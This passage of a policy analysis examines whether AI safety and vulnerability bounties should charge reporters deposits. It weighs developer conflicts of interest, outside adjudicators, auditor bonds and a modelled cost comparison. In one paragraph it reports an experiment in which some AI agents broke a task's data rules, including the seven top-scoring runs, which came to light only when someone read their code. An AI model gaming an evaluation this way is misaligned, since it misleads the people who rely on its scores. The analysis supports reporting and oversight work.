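| Reproducible security flaw | Run the demonstration | Wrong version, or a dispute over scope | Reasonable |
| Statistical failure | Repeat the prompt and judge each answer | Too few attempts, or a dispute over harm | Only with a published number of attempts |
| New evaluation | Review the questions, answers and code, then run it on several models | Reviewers disagree about what it measures | Poor |
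| Full audit | Examine methods and confidential evidence | Hardly anyone can repeat it | Only as a bond from a paid auditor |
| Critique of a company's claims | Weigh an argument | The company disagrees | None |

A security flaw in an AI product, such as one that exposes another user's conversations, is much like any other software bug. OpenAI's safety bounty also covers some cases that are harder to judge. For certain harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI (2026) requires "plausible and material harm", and it may reward faults outside its listed categories case by case. A researcher can't know beforehand how OpenAI will apply either standard. That uncertainty is tolerable if she risks only her time, but she would have good reason not to risk a $100 deposit as well.

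A checker can't verify a new evaluation only by rerunning it and comparing the scores. In the experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, and someone had to read the agents' code to find this out. Nobody seems to have measured well how often reviewers agree that an evaluation of a model is sound. Until someone does, the British approach of reviewing a design first and paying an advance makes more sense than charging the person who builds the evaluation.

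There may be no test of whether a critique is right. METR's objection that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey, for example, is a judgement about how much evidence a claim needs. Anthropic could disagree in good faith, and a deposit would only let it charge METR for the disagreement.

### The developer as judge in its own case

Under Cantina's *Bounties Terms of Use*, the company that pays for a bounty has "sole and final discretion" over a finding's severity and reward, though Cantina offers mediation to researchers who disagree. OpenAI's own teams triage reports to its safety bounty. Such arrangements are common for software, where a working demonstration makes a fault harder for the company to deny. If a report concerns harm or the quality of evidence, the developer can much more easily reject it without saying anything plainly false.

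Money from forfeited deposits is a small part of this problem. A thousand forfeits at $100 each would bring in $100,000, which is trivial for a large AI company, but admitting that a model is unsafe could delay a release, worry customers or be used in a lawsuit. If a critic published her claim after forfeiting a deposit, the company could also say that she had submitted it and lost. Giving the money to charity would not change that.

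An outside adjudicator would help only if they were independent of the developer. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) warns that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit may lose independence because they hope for repeat business. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the same risk "evaluator capture" and compares it with the situation before 2008, when credit-rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the debt they rated. An adjudicator who hears 200 disputes a year for one developer would have the same reason to favor that developer, since each reporter might appear only once. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer could assign the cases.

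Sun and colleagues describe a related gap in two published designs for paying AI agents. If the evaluator refuses to accept the work, the designs establish no other route to payment within a set time. Corrupting an evaluator normally takes a bribe, but no bribe is needed when the evaluator is also the customer or the developer whose model is at fault.

### Silence, and publication without notice

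A deposit can deter an unpaid critic, who doesn't have to report anything. Suppose a fix is worth $50 to her, writing the report takes $20 worth of her time, and there is a 60% chance that the developer will accept it. Without a deposit, she gains $10 on average by reporting the fault. With a $100 deposit that she forfeits if the developer rejects the report, she loses $30 on average, so she is better off not reporting it.

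She can also post the fault on social media immediately. Suppose the attention and the pressure on the company are worth $30 to her, and the risk of losing her account costs her $5 on average. After subtracting $20 for her time, she comes out $5 ahead by publishing, so the deposit has led her to make public a fault she would otherwise have reported privately. If the risk to her account costs her $15 instead, she stays silent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small change in a critic's circumstances can determine whether the developer hears nothing or learns about the fault at the same time as everyone else.

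A deposit would give people another reason to post problems with AI models in public instead of looking for the right reporting form. Many already post in public, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to reporting channels being hard to find. Some experienced researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

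Deposits would most discourage reports of flaws that affect several companies' models. If each developer took $100, someone who found a flaw in five developers' models would have to lock up $500, and one company might accept the report while another rejected it. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a reporter send one standard report to several developers and outside coordinators. A single deposit could cover all the recipients, but they would have to agree on who decides whether to return it. Card payments would also make anonymous reporting harder, and only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey allow it.

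The model by Oyama and colleagues suggests that developers with the most to lose from a breach should be the most careful about making reporting costly. Raising the damage from a breach tenfold, with no savings on triage counted, increased the harm from a costly reporting rule about 22-fold, partly because the rule then drove away every expert researcher. The model describes ordinary software bugs, but jailbreaks may be similar in one respect, since people who want to misuse an AI model look for the same weaknesses as the people who report them.

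### Whom each design burdens

| Design | Who bears the burden | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refund unless the report was in bad faith | People whose honest work looks careless | Polished junk may pass as honest |
| Free first report | Regular researchers | New accounts, unless someone checks identities |
| Waiver for people who can't pay | Applicants, who have to prove it | No help to people with nothing to win |
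| Forfeits go to a third party | Reporters, as before | The developer still gains from a rejection |
| Outside adjudicator | Whoever pays for it | It may depend on the developer |
| Deposit only for claims to a reward | People who want money | The developer may neglect unpaid reports |
| Bond posted by the developer | The developer | It attracts appeals from bad reporters |

Cantina already uses the first design, which protects people who misread the scope, as is easy to do with AI products. But its rules let a reviewer keep the deposit if a finding is "low-effort or AI-generated", even though a careful researcher may use AI to report a real fault. A better rule would penalise invented evidence, such as a transcript that doesn't match the developer's records, whatever tool produced it. An earlier version of Cantina's rules let the company behind each bounty choose the size of the deposit,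 so a company that wanted few reports could have set a high one.

Waivers would probably help less than they seem to. In the British tribunals, the number of claims did not recover when help with fees became easier to get. Waivers also wouldn't help a critic who can afford a $100 deposit but has nothing to gain by risking it.

Charging only people who claim a reward avoids this, and still deters people gambling on a prize. The developer could also deter them by offering smaller rewards. Oyama and colleagues find that, at their main numbers, a company that can freely adjust its rewards never gains from making reports costlier, since it can pay less instead. The weakness of charging only some people is that a developer could read the paid reports first and the free ones months later, so it should promise the same deadline for both.

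### Bonds for auditors and developers

Several proposals would make the person who judges an AI system put money at risk. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) has auditors stake tokens and vote on whether a "skill", a package that gives an AI agent new abilities, is safe. Those on the losing side lose part of their stake. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, honest auditors who were always right increased their stakes from 100 tokens to 189 over 600 rounds, and those who were right 80% of the time still reached 148. But the accompanying analysis assumes that all the other auditors vote truthfully and that their verdict is correct.

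*TRUST* (2026) proposes a similar penalty that depends on reputation. An auditor who disagrees with the consensus is penalised with probability

p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

where r is her reputation, from 0 to 1. If the minimum is 5% and the maximum 50%, an auditor with a reputation of 0.9 faces a 9.5% chance of a penalty, while one with 0.1 faces 45.5%. A newcomer who notices something the others missed therefore runs the greatest risk by saying so.

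Both schemes treat the majority as right, as token-curated registries do. If five auditors are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same AI model and share its mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. An outsider who corrects one of those shared mistakes loses money.

Proposals for bonds on audits of whole frontier models are harder to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that credible audits will reassure investors and customers and perhaps serve as evidence in court, so auditors will have paying clients and could afford a bond. It is difficult to decide who can challenge an audit. The developer has the evidence and a reason to dispute unfavourable findings, but hardly anyone else has the evidence to dispute favourable ones, so an auditor could protect her bond by being lenient. The bond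 would have to cover favourable findings too and stay locked, possibly for years, until later incidents have had time to contradict them.

A developer could also post a bond and forfeit part of it to the reporter whenever an outside adjudicator found that the developer had rejected a valid report or ignored one past a deadline. No AI developer appears to have done this. The payment would have to be fairly large, because few people whose reports are rejected will appeal. If one in ten does and 80% of those win, a payment of $1,250 costs the developer only $100 on average for each wrongful rejection. Payments of that size would attract people with worthless reports, so an appeal might require a small deposit. That would still be much easier on critics than a deposit with every report, since only those who appealed would pay it.

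### One thousand reports

The following example compares two designs with a bounty that requires no deposit. Every input is an assumption. Five percent of mass-produced reports are valid, compared with 60% of reports from careful researchers and unpaid critics. Reviewing each report costs $75 in staff time, and the developer wrongly rejects one in six valid reports.

Under the strict design, every report needs a $100 deposit, which the reporter loses unless the developer accepts the report. Under the milder design, a researcher's first report needs no deposit, and neither does any report that doesn't seek a reward. Later reports that seek a reward need a $100 deposit, which goes to charity if an outside reviewer finds bad faith and is otherwise returned. The first three rows show the assumed number of reports of each kind.

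| | No deposit | Strict design | Milder design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced reports | 600 | 120 | 240 |
| Careful reports seeking a reward | 250 | 200 | 240 |
| Reports from unpaid critics | 150 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 630 |
| Valid reports received | 270 | 144 | 246 |
| Validity rate | 27% | 41% | 39% |
| Valid reports accepted | 225 | 120 | 205 |
| Cost of review | $75,000 | $26,250 | $51,000 |

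The cost of the milder design includes $3,750 for the outside reviewer, assuming the reviewer examines 150 accusations of bad faith at $25 each.

The strict design saves the developer $48,750 but leads it to accept 105 fewer valid reports than with no deposit, a saving of about $464 for each report lost. The milder design saves $24,000 and loses 20 valid reports, or $1,200 for each. If an unreported fault costs the developer and its users $1,000 on average, the milder design is worth having and the strict one does more harm than good. The strict design would still look best to a manager who saw only the validity rate and the cost, because it has the highest validity rate and the lowest cost.

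Under the strict design, reporters forfeit $23,000, half of it from careful researchers and unpaid critics, including $2,300 on valid reports. Under the milder design, if the outside reviewer finds bad faith in 120 of the 150 cases and is wrong in six of those findings, honest people lose $600 in total.

These results depend heavily on how people respond to the deposit. If mass submitters can easily open new accounts and use the free first report repeatedly, the milder design might reduce their reports by only 20%, to 480. It would then save $6,000 and lose 10 accepted reports. That is a saving of $600 for each accepted report lost, so at $1,000 per fault the design would no longer be worth having. The free first report therefore works only if the developer or platform checks identities, which keeps out some people who need to stay anonymous. They could still use the unpaid route, as long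 as the developer reads those reports.
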